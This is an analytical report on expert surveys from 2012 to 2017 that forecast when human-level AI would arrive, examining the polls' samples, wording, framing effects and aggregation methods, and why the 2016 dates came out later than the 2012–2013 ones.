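| PT-AI conference | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

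The dates are medians from Müller and Bostrom's own chapter. Müller and Bostrom sent a single form to anyone who belonged to more than one group and counted the answer once in each of that person's groups, so somewhat fewer than 170 people responded.

Readers who look up these polls are likely to find different dates for the most-cited authors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* and an older version of AI Impacts' list of surveys both give 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the dates for all respondents together, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The mistake makes the most-cited authors look ten years more optimistic about the 50% date than they were, and exactly as optimistic as the AGI conference-goers. The poll page also gives PT-AI's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who replied.

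The most-cited authors' dates are oddly spaced, with 26 years between the 10% and 50% dates and only 20 between the 50% and 90% dates. A single forecaster would normally leave a longer gap at the end, because HLMI might take centuries. The most likely explanation is that the medians leave out people who ticked "never". Four times as many people ticked it for the 90% date as for the 50% date, so the 90% figure comes from a slightly different and more optimistic set of people. With only 29 replies, a few such omissions could move the last date by many years, though the chapter does not break down the "never" answers by group.

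### Where 2040 comes from

Attendees of AGI conferences made up 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited but 42% of those who replied, and they gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. A pooled median must lie between the lowest and highest group medians, so without the AGI group the combined date would have been between 2048 and 2050, eight to ten years later than the headline figure of 2040.

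It is a little surprising that the AGI group's answers moved the combined median all the way to that group's own median of 2040, instead of part of the way, to perhaps 2044. Respondents probably favored round numbers. If many people in every group answered exactly 2040, those identical answers would fill the middle of the ranked list, and the combined median could easily be 2040.

The AGI group made no real difference to the 10% date, since all four medians were between 2020 and 2024. Its effect on the 90% date is harder to work out, because the other three medians ranged from 2070 to 2093. The superintelligence forecasts followed the same pattern as the 50% date. The AGI group's median was a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 60% for PT-AI, 55% for the Greek association and 50% for the most-cited authors. The combined figure was 75%, well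 above the other three medians.

Walsh (2017), who reported his own poll in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll were leading experts, and that people who choose to work on general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early. Those people also had the highest response rate. Müller and Bostrom thought this was partly because people were more likely to answer pollsters they knew. The first two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, while most people in the other two would not have heard of them. The response rates fit this explanation, at 49% and 65% in the first two groups and 10% and 29% in the other two.

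Müller and Bostrom published each group's figures and summarised the even-odds date as "around 2040–2050", which covers all four groups. But 2050 is a better figure for what mainstream AI researchers expected in 2013. Both groups of mainstream researchers gave that date, although they had only 55 replies between them.

### Neural networks among seventeen options

The question about research approaches is the nearest thing in these polls to a test of whether the ImageNet result had registered. Respondents could tick as many of 17 options as they liked, the last being that no method would ever contribute. The chapter gives the share of respondents who ticked each one, and the main results were these:

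| Approach | Share ticking it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine several mental abilities in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (machines that learn through a body) | 34.9% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
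| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Bayesian nets (models that reason with probabilities) | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth, even though most computer vision researchers had ignored them until a few months earlier. But a tick was a weak endorsement, since respondents ticked almost five options each on average, and three in five still did not tick neural networks. AlexNet had combined a neural network with a large dataset and fast graphics chips, which the form listed as three separate items. Between 35% and 40% of respondents ticked each one, but the chapter does not report how many ticked all three.

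These numbers can't show whether opinions had changed, because nobody had given the same list to similar respondents before October 2012. The list also had no option for deep learning, or even for machine learning as a whole. One anonymous respondent complained that it should have had a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. Both people impressed by AlexNet and people who had liked neural networks since the 1980s could have ticked "artificial neural networks".

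The timing of the four polls gives a rough substitute for a before-and-after test. PT-AI participants answered about a month after the ImageNet result, and the most-cited authors about seven months after it. If the result was changing minds, the later group should have ticked neural networks more often. Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on any approach except whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which 46% of the AGI group ticked and none of the most-cited authors did. With 43 people in one group and 29 in the other, the comparison would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 23 percentage points. The two groups were also philosophers and senior engineers, who might have disagreed about neural networks anyway.

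None of the several dozen written comments that PT-AI published mentions deep learning or ImageNet. Computer scientist Bart Selman, asked for a comment, named IBM's *Jeopardy!* program Watson, self-driving cars and "progress in machine learning" as recent successes, and thought that data, computing power and better techniques were speeding up the field. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, wrote that current progress was rapid. Robert Wenzel, who had attended AI conferences in the 1990s and the Oxford one in 2012, saw no significant progress between them. An anonymous respondent considered automatic learning the only promising field, but expected it to need new methods and many decades to mature. Some of these people had clearly noticed that machine learning was doing well, but they did not attribute this to a single contest.

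Müller and Bostrom also found no important links between the approaches respondents ticked and the years they chose. In particular, people who favoured neural networks did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner or later than people who did not. AlexNet could therefore have converted a respondent to neural networks in October 2012 without changing their date. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, gave one reason for caution in his comment, which was that he thought "unknown unknowns" mattered most for the timing. He compared AI with the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that it could not fully succeed.

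The ranking deserves some suspicion. Probability theory had been the most popular technique at the AGI conference in 2009, yet Bayesian nets came last here with 2.6%. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only 2 ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI. Most of those 30 therefore either skipped the question about dates or gave inconsistent answers, saying that HLMI might arrive but that no method would contribute to it. Müller and Bostrom called the list an eclectic mix and said that the particular options were not of much significance.

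### The people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI in 1972, was a keynote speaker at PT-AI and refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told the organisers, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His refusal illustrates the main worry about the sample, which is that the replies may come mostly from people who take HLMI seriously, since someone who considers the idea impossible or confused has little reason to predict when it will arrive. Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this by asking invitees to reply even, or especially, if they thought the exercise futile.

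They then tried to find out what the silent majority thought. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three gave in. The two most-cited authors turned out to be extremely optimistic: working back from the differences in the chapter, their average 10%, 50% and 90% dates were about 2015, 2025 and 2030. The third person, from PT-AI, gave later dates than most of that group. (The chapter's figures put this person's 50% date at about 2083 if one starts from the group's mean and 2103 if one starts from its median, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

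Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but admitted that three people were too few for a confident judgment. The check is weaker still because the other 25 of the 28 refused again. Someone as hostile as Dreyfus would have been the least likely to answer a second email, so the check would mostly have reached people who had been too busy the first time.

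A poll with a higher response rate gives some idea of how many sceptics might be missing. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ask 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of major contributions, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

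Etzioni presented these results as a correction to Bostrom's. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the two polls agreed. More than half of the most-cited authors had put the 50% date for HLMI more than 25 years away, so most people should have chosen "more than 25 years" for the harder goal of superintelligence. Russell had chosen it himself. He and Dafoe were right about the dates, but the share of "never" answers is harder to reconcile, since only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had answered "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. Some of the AAAI fellows may have accepted that HLMI was possible and rejected only superintelligence, or sceptics who would not fill in a longer form may have answered Etzioni's single question. If a quarter of all 100 most-cited authors had been firm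 sceptics about HLMI too, and the rest had answered like the 29 who replied, the group's median would be the date two-thirds of the way up the list instead of halfway, which is well after 2050.

Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom's view that the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. This counts against the suspicion that the pollsters had designed the questions to produce alarmingly early dates. Muehlhauser gave such polls little weight because, he said, AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-range forecasting, where their record was "mixed at best".

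Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to get well-founded predictions. Several respondents also had doubts about their own answers. Rolf Pfeifer, a robotics researcher, found it extremely hard to go beyond guessing, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), complained that the questions "invite us not to think carefully". The poll is still useful evidence because this report is about what researchers believed, but some respondents may have formed their views only while answering the questions.

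### Has anyone repeated it?

Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would later repeat the exact questionnaire to see how opinions had moved, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with comparable expert groups. Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Questionnaire*, opened a version to the general public in July 2014 and promised to post the results, but PT-AI's results page now contains only a reference to their chapter. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) went back to respondents from the 2016 survey, not those from 2012 and 2013. The chapter also appeared on a preprint server in August 2025, which makes it look like a new poll, but the abstract is unchanged and still gives the 2012 and 2013 figures.

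The closest thing to a repeat is Walsh's survey of January and February 2017, which used the same definition of HLMI and the same three probabilities. Walsh expected that successes in deep learning might have brought the dates forward. The median dates were 2035, 2061 and 2109 among 200 AI experts, who were authors from two leading general AI conferences, and 2033, 2065 and 2118 among 101 robotics experts. He also polled 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Their 50% date was 2039, almost the same as the 2040 of Müller and Bostrom's combined sample.

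Walsh's AI experts put the 50% date for HLMI 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had, but leaving out the respondents from the AGI conferences removes about half of that gap. The remaining 11 to 13 years could have several causes. Four years had passed between the surveys without HLMI, which by itself moves the date later. Walsh's respondents also judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation before answering the HLMI question, and this may have reminded them how varied human work is.

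Walsh also offered a much coarser set of options: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Someone who expected HLMI in 2060 had to choose between 2050 and 2075, and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between the nearest two options. The 2061 figure therefore shows only that the middle answer fell between 2050 and 2075, and 2050 was the date the most-cited authors gave in 2013. The 90% dates are even less certain, because they fall after 2100 and depend on the date Walsh assigned to "after 2100", which he does not state.

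## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers, the people closest to the change that began in 2012. None of Müller and Bostrom's four groups had consisted of such researchers. The best-known result of the 2016 survey is a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061. That number depends on several choices about wording and arithmetic, and other choices that look just as reasonable give anything from 40 years to more than a century.

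### Who answered

Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two leading conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then known as NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. People with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, so the team did not mention the topic in the invitation. They also kept the survey to about 12 minutes, promised confidentiality and offered a reward, which AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives as $250 for every tenth person.

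Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. This let the team cover many topics in 12 minutes, but each result is based on far fewer than 352 people. Between 24 and 52 people gave dates for each of the 32 milestones, and between 59 and 71 answered each question about the causes of progress.

Grace and colleagues compared public information on the people who replied and on 399 who did not. The two groups had similar mixes of home regions, but those who replied averaged fewer citations (2,740 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call the differences small and found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's date for HLMI. Experience did make a large difference in another of their methods for estimating a date, which asks people how far their field has come.

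Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive. About 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal", and 33% said "a little" or "very little", where "a little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. The dates given by that 33% are probably rough guesses. Respondents were also asked how likely it was that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 50%, the same as the most-cited authors of 2013 had given to a similar question.

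### Every task or every job

In this survey HLMI meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The team also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, as Müller and Bostrom had told theirs.

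The other target, full automation of labor, is the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have full automation, or be very close to it. Full automation might even come first, because the machines need only be possible to build, whereas HLMI requires that they exist. A consistent respondent would therefore not give full automation a later date than HLMI.

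Grace and colleagues suspected that any single wording would bias the answers in some unknown way, so they estimated the date in three ways. They asked most respondents directly about HLMI. A smaller group predicted when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last to go and predicted dates for its automation and, finally, for full automation of labor. Instead of making predictions, some respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their own research area had covered since they joined it, and the team calculated a date from that.

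For the direct question and the series of jobs, half the respondents answered in years (the fixed-probabilities framing) and half in percentages (the fixed-years framing). AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers:

| Target | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
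| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40) |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| A job among the last to go | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |

The last figure for HLMI covers 40 years, while the others in its column cover 50, because of a typo in the survey. (The paper gives the intervals as 10, 25 and 50 years, which matches neither version of the question.) The typo happens to allow a direct comparison between the two ways of asking. People asked for a number of years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while people asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance over the same period.

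The framing also affected the forecasts for jobs. Those who answered in years gave a 50% chance of automating AI research within 50 years, while those who answered in percentages gave it 10%. For truck drivers, both groups put the chance within ten years at 50%, so the framing seems to matter most when the event is far away. The milestones, most of which respondents expected fairly soon, fit this pattern. For 15 of them, people answering in years gave a median 50% date of exactly ten years. Among people answering in percentages, the median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of these, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

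One possible explanation is that people asked to name a year pick one within a lifetime, while people asked for the probability of a remote and strange event give a small number to be safe. Grace (2017) mentions in *Some survey results!* that earlier tests on paid online workers also found the effect, so it is not limited to machine learning researchers. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting research on which framing is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

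### Why jobs got later dates

Forecasts differed more between tasks (HLMI) and jobs (full automation) than between the framings. The median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 for full automation, although full automation logically cannot come later than HLMI. (A summary table in the paper gives 100 years instead of 90.) In the percentages framing, the forecast chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. HLMI was even forecast to come ten years before the automation of AI research, which is one of the tasks HLMI would have to do.

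Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, wondered what job could possibly take 40 years longer to automate than AI research, which respondents had rated the hardest of the four. Part of the answer is that respondents had just named such a job themselves, with a median estimate of 100 years. The order of the questions probably made the estimates later. Someone who estimates 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers has to give a later date for a job that will be among the last to be automated, and full automation can't come before that. Respondents to the direct question hadn't made these estimates first.

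Even the respondents who were asked about individual jobs before full automation were not fully consistent. Full automation includes the last job to be automated, so each person's date for full automation should be at least as late as their date for that job, and the same should hold for the medians. But the medians are 90 years for full automation and 100 years for the last job. Some respondents must have contradicted themselves, unless many skipped one of the two questions.

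Only the direct question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so their dates for full automation could allow for wars and collapses. This can explain very little of the gap between 40 years and 90, because to account for it respondents would have to think that a long interruption was more likely than not.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which studies the 2023 repeat of the survey, argues that the questions about tasks and jobs are two framings of a single question, and that analysts should combine the answers into one estimate. Adamczewski worried that readers would otherwise choose whichever date suited them. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found that six quoted only the earlier date, for HLMI, one quoted both dates, and the rest quoted neither. But combining the answers gives a sensible estimate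 only if their errors roughly cancel out, which nobody has shown. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded respondents of difficulties they would otherwise have overlooked, which would make the later date the better estimate, or it may have led them to space out the jobs for neatness, which would make it the worse one.

### From three answers to one curve

The headline figure of 45 years is an aggregate forecast, the number of years until the average of all the respondents' curves reaches 50%, so it does not appear in the table. Grace and colleagues drew those curves from the gamma family, which start at zero today, rise towards 100% and can have a long tail. Each curve is determined by two numbers, *k*, which sets its shape, and *θ*, which stretches it along the time axis. For *k* = 2, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × e^(−*t*/*θ*).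 For each respondent, the team chose the *k* and *θ* that gave the smallest total squared difference between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

Averaging the fitted curves can give a later date than the simple median, as an example with two invented respondents shows. Suppose that Maria and Tom give the median answers for HLMI from the table. Maria answers in years and gives 15, 40 and 100, while Tom answers in percentages and gives 1%, 10% and 30% for 10, 20 and 40 years. The gamma curve that best fits Maria's answers reaches 50% after about 41 years, and the one that best fits Tom's reaches it after about 58. At 49 years, Maria's curve is at about 60% and Tom's at about 40%, so the average is 50% and their aggregate date is 49 years. The simple median is Maria's 40 years, because Tom did not name a year.

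Averaging curves can also make the 50% date earlier. Suppose two people's 50% dates are 20 and 60 years away, and both have curves with *k* = 2. The midpoint of their dates is 40 years, but their average curve reaches 50% after 33 years, when one curve is at 76% and the other at 24%. The survey's respondents disagreed widely, which is probably why their aggregate date was 45 years rather than closer to 49.

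The aggregate dates for full automation of labor are 20 years for a 10% chance and 122 years for a 50% chance, which the paper's abstract rounds to 120. The simple medians are much less optimistic about the near term, at 50 years for a 10% chance and a probability close to zero within 20 years. A minority who expected full automation soon must have pulled the aggregate 10% date forward. If one person in ten were nearly certain that it would arrive within 20 years and the other nine thought this impossible, the average probability would be close to 10%, though nobody held that view. The effect is smaller for HLMI, which has an aggregate 10% date of 9 years and a simple median of 15.

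Adamczewski found that the gamma curves misstate many people's answers, because a curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The fitting method also treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, so it sometimes fits two answers perfectly and ignores the third. One person in the 2023 survey put the chance within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%. When Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed. Choosing between the average and the median of the curves made much more difference. The 2016 answers probably behave the same way because the questions were the same, so the 45-year figure probably depends little on the use of gamma curves and a good deal on the decision to average.

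### Where respondents had studied

The largest difference Grace and colleagues found between groups was regional. In the aggregate forecasts, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years according to Asian respondents and within 74 years according to North American respondents. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). The team used the place of a respondent's first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved to other parts of the world.

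Citations, seniority, gender and the framing of the question don't explain the gap. The team's regression, which controls for all of these, implies that people from North American universities put HLMI almost three times as far away as people from Asian universities did, and people from European universities about 1.7 times as far away. Answering in years instead of percentages brought a person's date forward by only about 30%.

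The two groups gave almost the same forecast for truck driving, about 10 years. The Asian respondents forecast 10 years for retail sales and 104 for full automation, while the other group forecast 20 and 169. The groups differed mainly over distant events, on which nobody had much evidence. Grace and colleagues do not explain the gap.

Respondents seem to have been unaware of how far apart their forecasts were. The team asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and Grace reports that more than half said "not much". Forecasts varied so widely that many of these respondents must have been wrong about this. Most had probably never compared forecasts with colleagues, so they had no way to correct the mistake.

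### How far each field has come

The third route began with Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012, two months before the ImageNet result, he attended a conference on uncertainty in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he recalls guessing that his area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up noticeably. A few others there with two decades of experience roughly agreed.

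Hanson kept asking people he met at events. Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human level, Murray Shanahan estimated 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar said that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems (such as timetables, where many conditions must hold at once) had already passed human level twenty years earlier. To stop people from choosing areas because they had gone well, he asked them to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years before.

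By January 2015 Hanson had answers from ten named experts and the group at the 2012 conference, and most of the estimates were 10% or less. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists them in a table. Six entries included a comment on the pace of progress, and only Dollar reported a speed-up.

If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level AI in *T* years, it will need another *T*/*f* − *T* years at the same pace. A field that has covered 10% in 20 years therefore has 180 years left, and one that has covered 5% in the same time has 380. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this formula to all of Hanson's usable answers up to 2017 and gets a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives exactly this figure, because eight of the 380 years had passed by 2020.

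In 2012 and 2013, experts who gave a date expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, while experts who described past progress implied a wait of centuries. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) considers possible reasons for the conflict. One is that people who estimate directly when a project will finish tend to be badly overoptimistic, and looking at past progress corrects for this. Hanson would favour that explanation. According to a summary by AI Impacts, he distrusts researchers' 50-year forecasts, partly because rewording the question changes the answer, as happened in 2016. But Grace pointed out that Hanson had asked only a few people, in conversation, and that their answers matched his own opinion. Researchers might also expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI before the others catch up.

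She also raised the subtler possibility that people might regard steady exponential growth as "no acceleration". If a field's ability doubled every five years and had gone from 0.6% to 10% of human level in the past twenty, an expert might truthfully say that it had come about 10% of the way at a steady pace. Hanson's calculation would then put human level almost 200 years away, but the field would need only a little over three more doublings, which would take about 17 years. So the answers can't be turned into a date without knowing what kind of steady progress the expert had in mind, which Hanson's question doesn't specify.

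### The same sum in 2016

The 2016 survey put Hanson's question to more people, this time in writing. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest, how many years they had spent in it and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out four that said the area had already reached human level. The median implied date was 2056, 40 years after the survey. The median answer to the direct question about HLMI in the years framing was also 40 years, so the conflict that Grace had described in 2015 seemed to have disappeared.

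It reappears when one sorts the answers by experience:

| Time in the area | Answers | Median implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more (also included in the row above) | 8 | 2162 |

Hanson questioned only people with at least twenty years of experience. Restricting the 2016 sample in the same way raises the implied wait for human-level AI, counted from 2020, from 36 years to 142. That closes a little under a third of the gap to Hanson's figure of 372 years, but the restricted sample has only eight answers, which is very few to rely on.

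Veterans and newcomers can differ this much even if they agree about what has happened. Suppose that a field covered 0.5% of the distance each year from 1996 to 2011, and 4% a year from 2011 to 2016. Someone who was there for all twenty years saw it cover 27.5%, and at that average rate the rest would take 53 more years. Someone who arrived in 2011 saw only the fast years, and at that rate the rest would take 18.

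The newcomers' forecast is better if deep learning has permanently sped up progress, but the veterans' longer view is more useful if the years since 2011 were a burst like earlier ones in AI. AI Impacts mentions both possibilities, and adds that less experienced people may overrate what they have seen. The median date for the whole sample, 2056, depends heavily on how many newcomers it included. People who didn't respond had on average two and a half more years in the field, so a full response would probably have produced a later date.

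AI Impacts also compared people who named a broad area, such as machine learning or deep learning, with people who named a narrow one, such as robotics. The median implied wait, counted from 2020, was 32 years for broad areas and 44 for narrow ones. This is odd, since human-level machine learning as a whole should require human-level performance in its parts. The comparison is also shaky, because AI Impacts counts 69 answers in one group and 70 in the other, a total of 139, though it started with only 107.

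### A faster second half

Grace and colleagues asked the same respondents whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. Of those who answered, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. Another table in the paper lists 65% and 11%, with 24% seeing no difference. Because so few respondents saw each question, the 67% could easily be off by nine points either way, but sampling error can't explain a majority that large.

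The median respondent had been in the field for six years, so the second half of their career began around mid-2013. For anyone with up to seven years' experience, the entire second half came after the ImageNet contest. Most respondents were therefore saying that progress had been faster since then than in the few years before.

Researchers apparently saw the speed-up continue after the 2012 contest, since only one in ten chose the first half of their career as the period of faster progress. For a six-year career, the first half ran from 2010 to 2013 and included AlexNet. Many researchers should therefore have chosen it if they had regarded AlexNet as a single leap followed by a return to normal.

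The people Hanson met after 2014 also reported acceleration. In July 2015 David Kelley, an expert on big data, told him that progress had accelerated only in the previous two or three years. In 2016 Henry Kautz reported a noticeable acceleration in language processing over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault reported one in robotics over the same period. Including Dollar's, there were reports of acceleration in four of the nine entries with comments on the pace, and the three new ones all dated the change to between 2011 and 2013. However, Kelley, Kautz and Legault still put their field's progress over twenty years at 5% or 10%, no more than people had told Hanson in 2012, and thought it had a very long way to go.

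This is the best evidence from the period that researchers noticed the change, but it is weak evidence about their timelines. Respondents were not asked whether they had changed their own forecasts for HLMI. They were asked only about progress in their own area, and someone who saw speech recognition improve faster need not expect robots to match surgeons sooner. Half of the respondents had also joined the field in 2010 or later, too recently to compare the pace of 2013–2016 with that of, for instance, the 1990s.

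It's also unclear how unusual the 67% figure is, because no one had asked similar researchers the same question before 2012. People in a growing field may always feel that progress was fastest in the latest years. They remember those years better, they have learned enough to appreciate new results, and there are more colleagues producing them. The only baseline is Hanson's early answers, which included one speed-up in six entries. Those answers came from older people in other subfields who were thinking about twenty years instead of six.

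The perceived speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the respondents' own dates. Extrapolating past progress assumes a constant pace. If progress keeps accelerating, human-level AI should arrive before the extrapolated date of 2056, as AI Impacts notes. Two-thirds of the respondents thought progress in their areas had been speeding up, yet the median direct forecast was also 40 years, which fits a constant pace. They may reasonably have expected the boom to fade, or the last part of the work to be the hardest. But many had given the question little thought, and it's just as likely that they didn't consider the speed-up when choosing a date.

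### What they thought had driven progress

Grace and colleagues also asked what had caused the past decade's progress in AI. Each respondent considered up to three scenarios, each with one input to AI progress scarcer since 2006, and estimated how much less progress there would have been.

| What changes in the imagined history | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gets 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 64 | 50% |
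| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |

These losses add up to far more than 100%, so they do not measure each ingredient's share of the progress. The ingredients depend on one another, because funding pays for computers and researchers, and an algorithm for training large networks is of little use without the hardware to run it. The scenarios also differ in severity. A fall in computing costs by a factor of 5 instead of 20 is roughly half the progress on a logarithmic scale, while the other four scenarios halve the ingredient itself. The sample answers in the instructions may also have influenced the responses, since most of the questions suggested 20% and the one about researchers also suggested 50%.

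Even so, the respondents thought that cheaper computing had contributed as much to the advances as better algorithms, with data not far behind, which is a fair description of how AlexNet had won. This may be one reason why the boom did not lead them to forecast early dates for HLMI. The cost of computing had been falling for decades, and researchers who credited it with much of the progress could see the advances after 2012 as the result of a trend that their forecasts had already allowed for.

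## Why the 2016 dates came out later than the 2012–2013 dates

In 2012 and 2013 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. In 2016 the median answer to the most similar question was 40 years. Grace reported this as 2057, though 40 years from the survey is 2056. She found the later date surprising because machine learning had made so much progress since the previous polls. The 2016 survey opened seven weeks after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

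Scott Alexander also found the change since 2012 confusing. In a commentary that Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) reposted, he wrote that almost everyone agreed AI had advanced much faster than expected, so the experts' dates should have moved earlier.

| Poll | Target | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Years to 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups, 2012–2013 | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 27 |
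| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | Most professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 37 |
| Grace and colleagues, answers in years, 2016 | Every task | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 | 40 |
| Walsh, AI experts, 2017 | Most professions | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 44 |
| Walsh, robotics experts, 2017 | Most professions | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 48 |
| Walsh, news readers, 2017 | Most professions | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 22 |

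The first and third rows differ by 16 years at the 50% level. Part of this gap could be a real change of opinion, but the two polls also used different definitions, respondents and question formats, and were more than three years apart.

### A harder target

The 2016 team deliberately made Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI harder to meet. Instead of matching a typical human in most professions, machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace explained that the team made the change partly because they feared people took the old definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. Müller and Bostrom had not considered it low, since they believed a machine meeting it would very likely pass the Turing test.

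In principle, the change could matter a lot. The 2016 respondents who answered about jobs gave a median of 10 years until a 50% chance of automating truck driving, and 100 years for one of the last jobs to be automated. Someone who believed those figures would expect machines to be able to do most professions decades before they could do everything. The survey's four named jobs were not a representative sample of professions, but the gap between an ordinary job and the hardest one is so wide that this hardly matters.

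People seem not to read definitions so closely. The 2016 medians, for instance, put HLMI ten years before the automation of AI research. Alexander agreed that the stricter wording ought to produce later dates, but he doubted that people who contradicted themselves about HLMI and full automation had weighed the wording so carefully. He thought the difference in dates more likely came from the respondents.

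Walsh's survey is the best test of this explanation, because it used Müller and Bostrom's definition less than a year after the 2016 survey. If the harder definition had caused most of the delay, his experts should have given dates near 2040 or 2050. They gave 2061 and 2065, later than the dates machine learning researchers gave under the harder definition. Grace and colleagues took the similarity between Walsh's results and their own as a sign that their findings would hold beyond machine learning, but did not mention that the two surveys defined HLMI differently.

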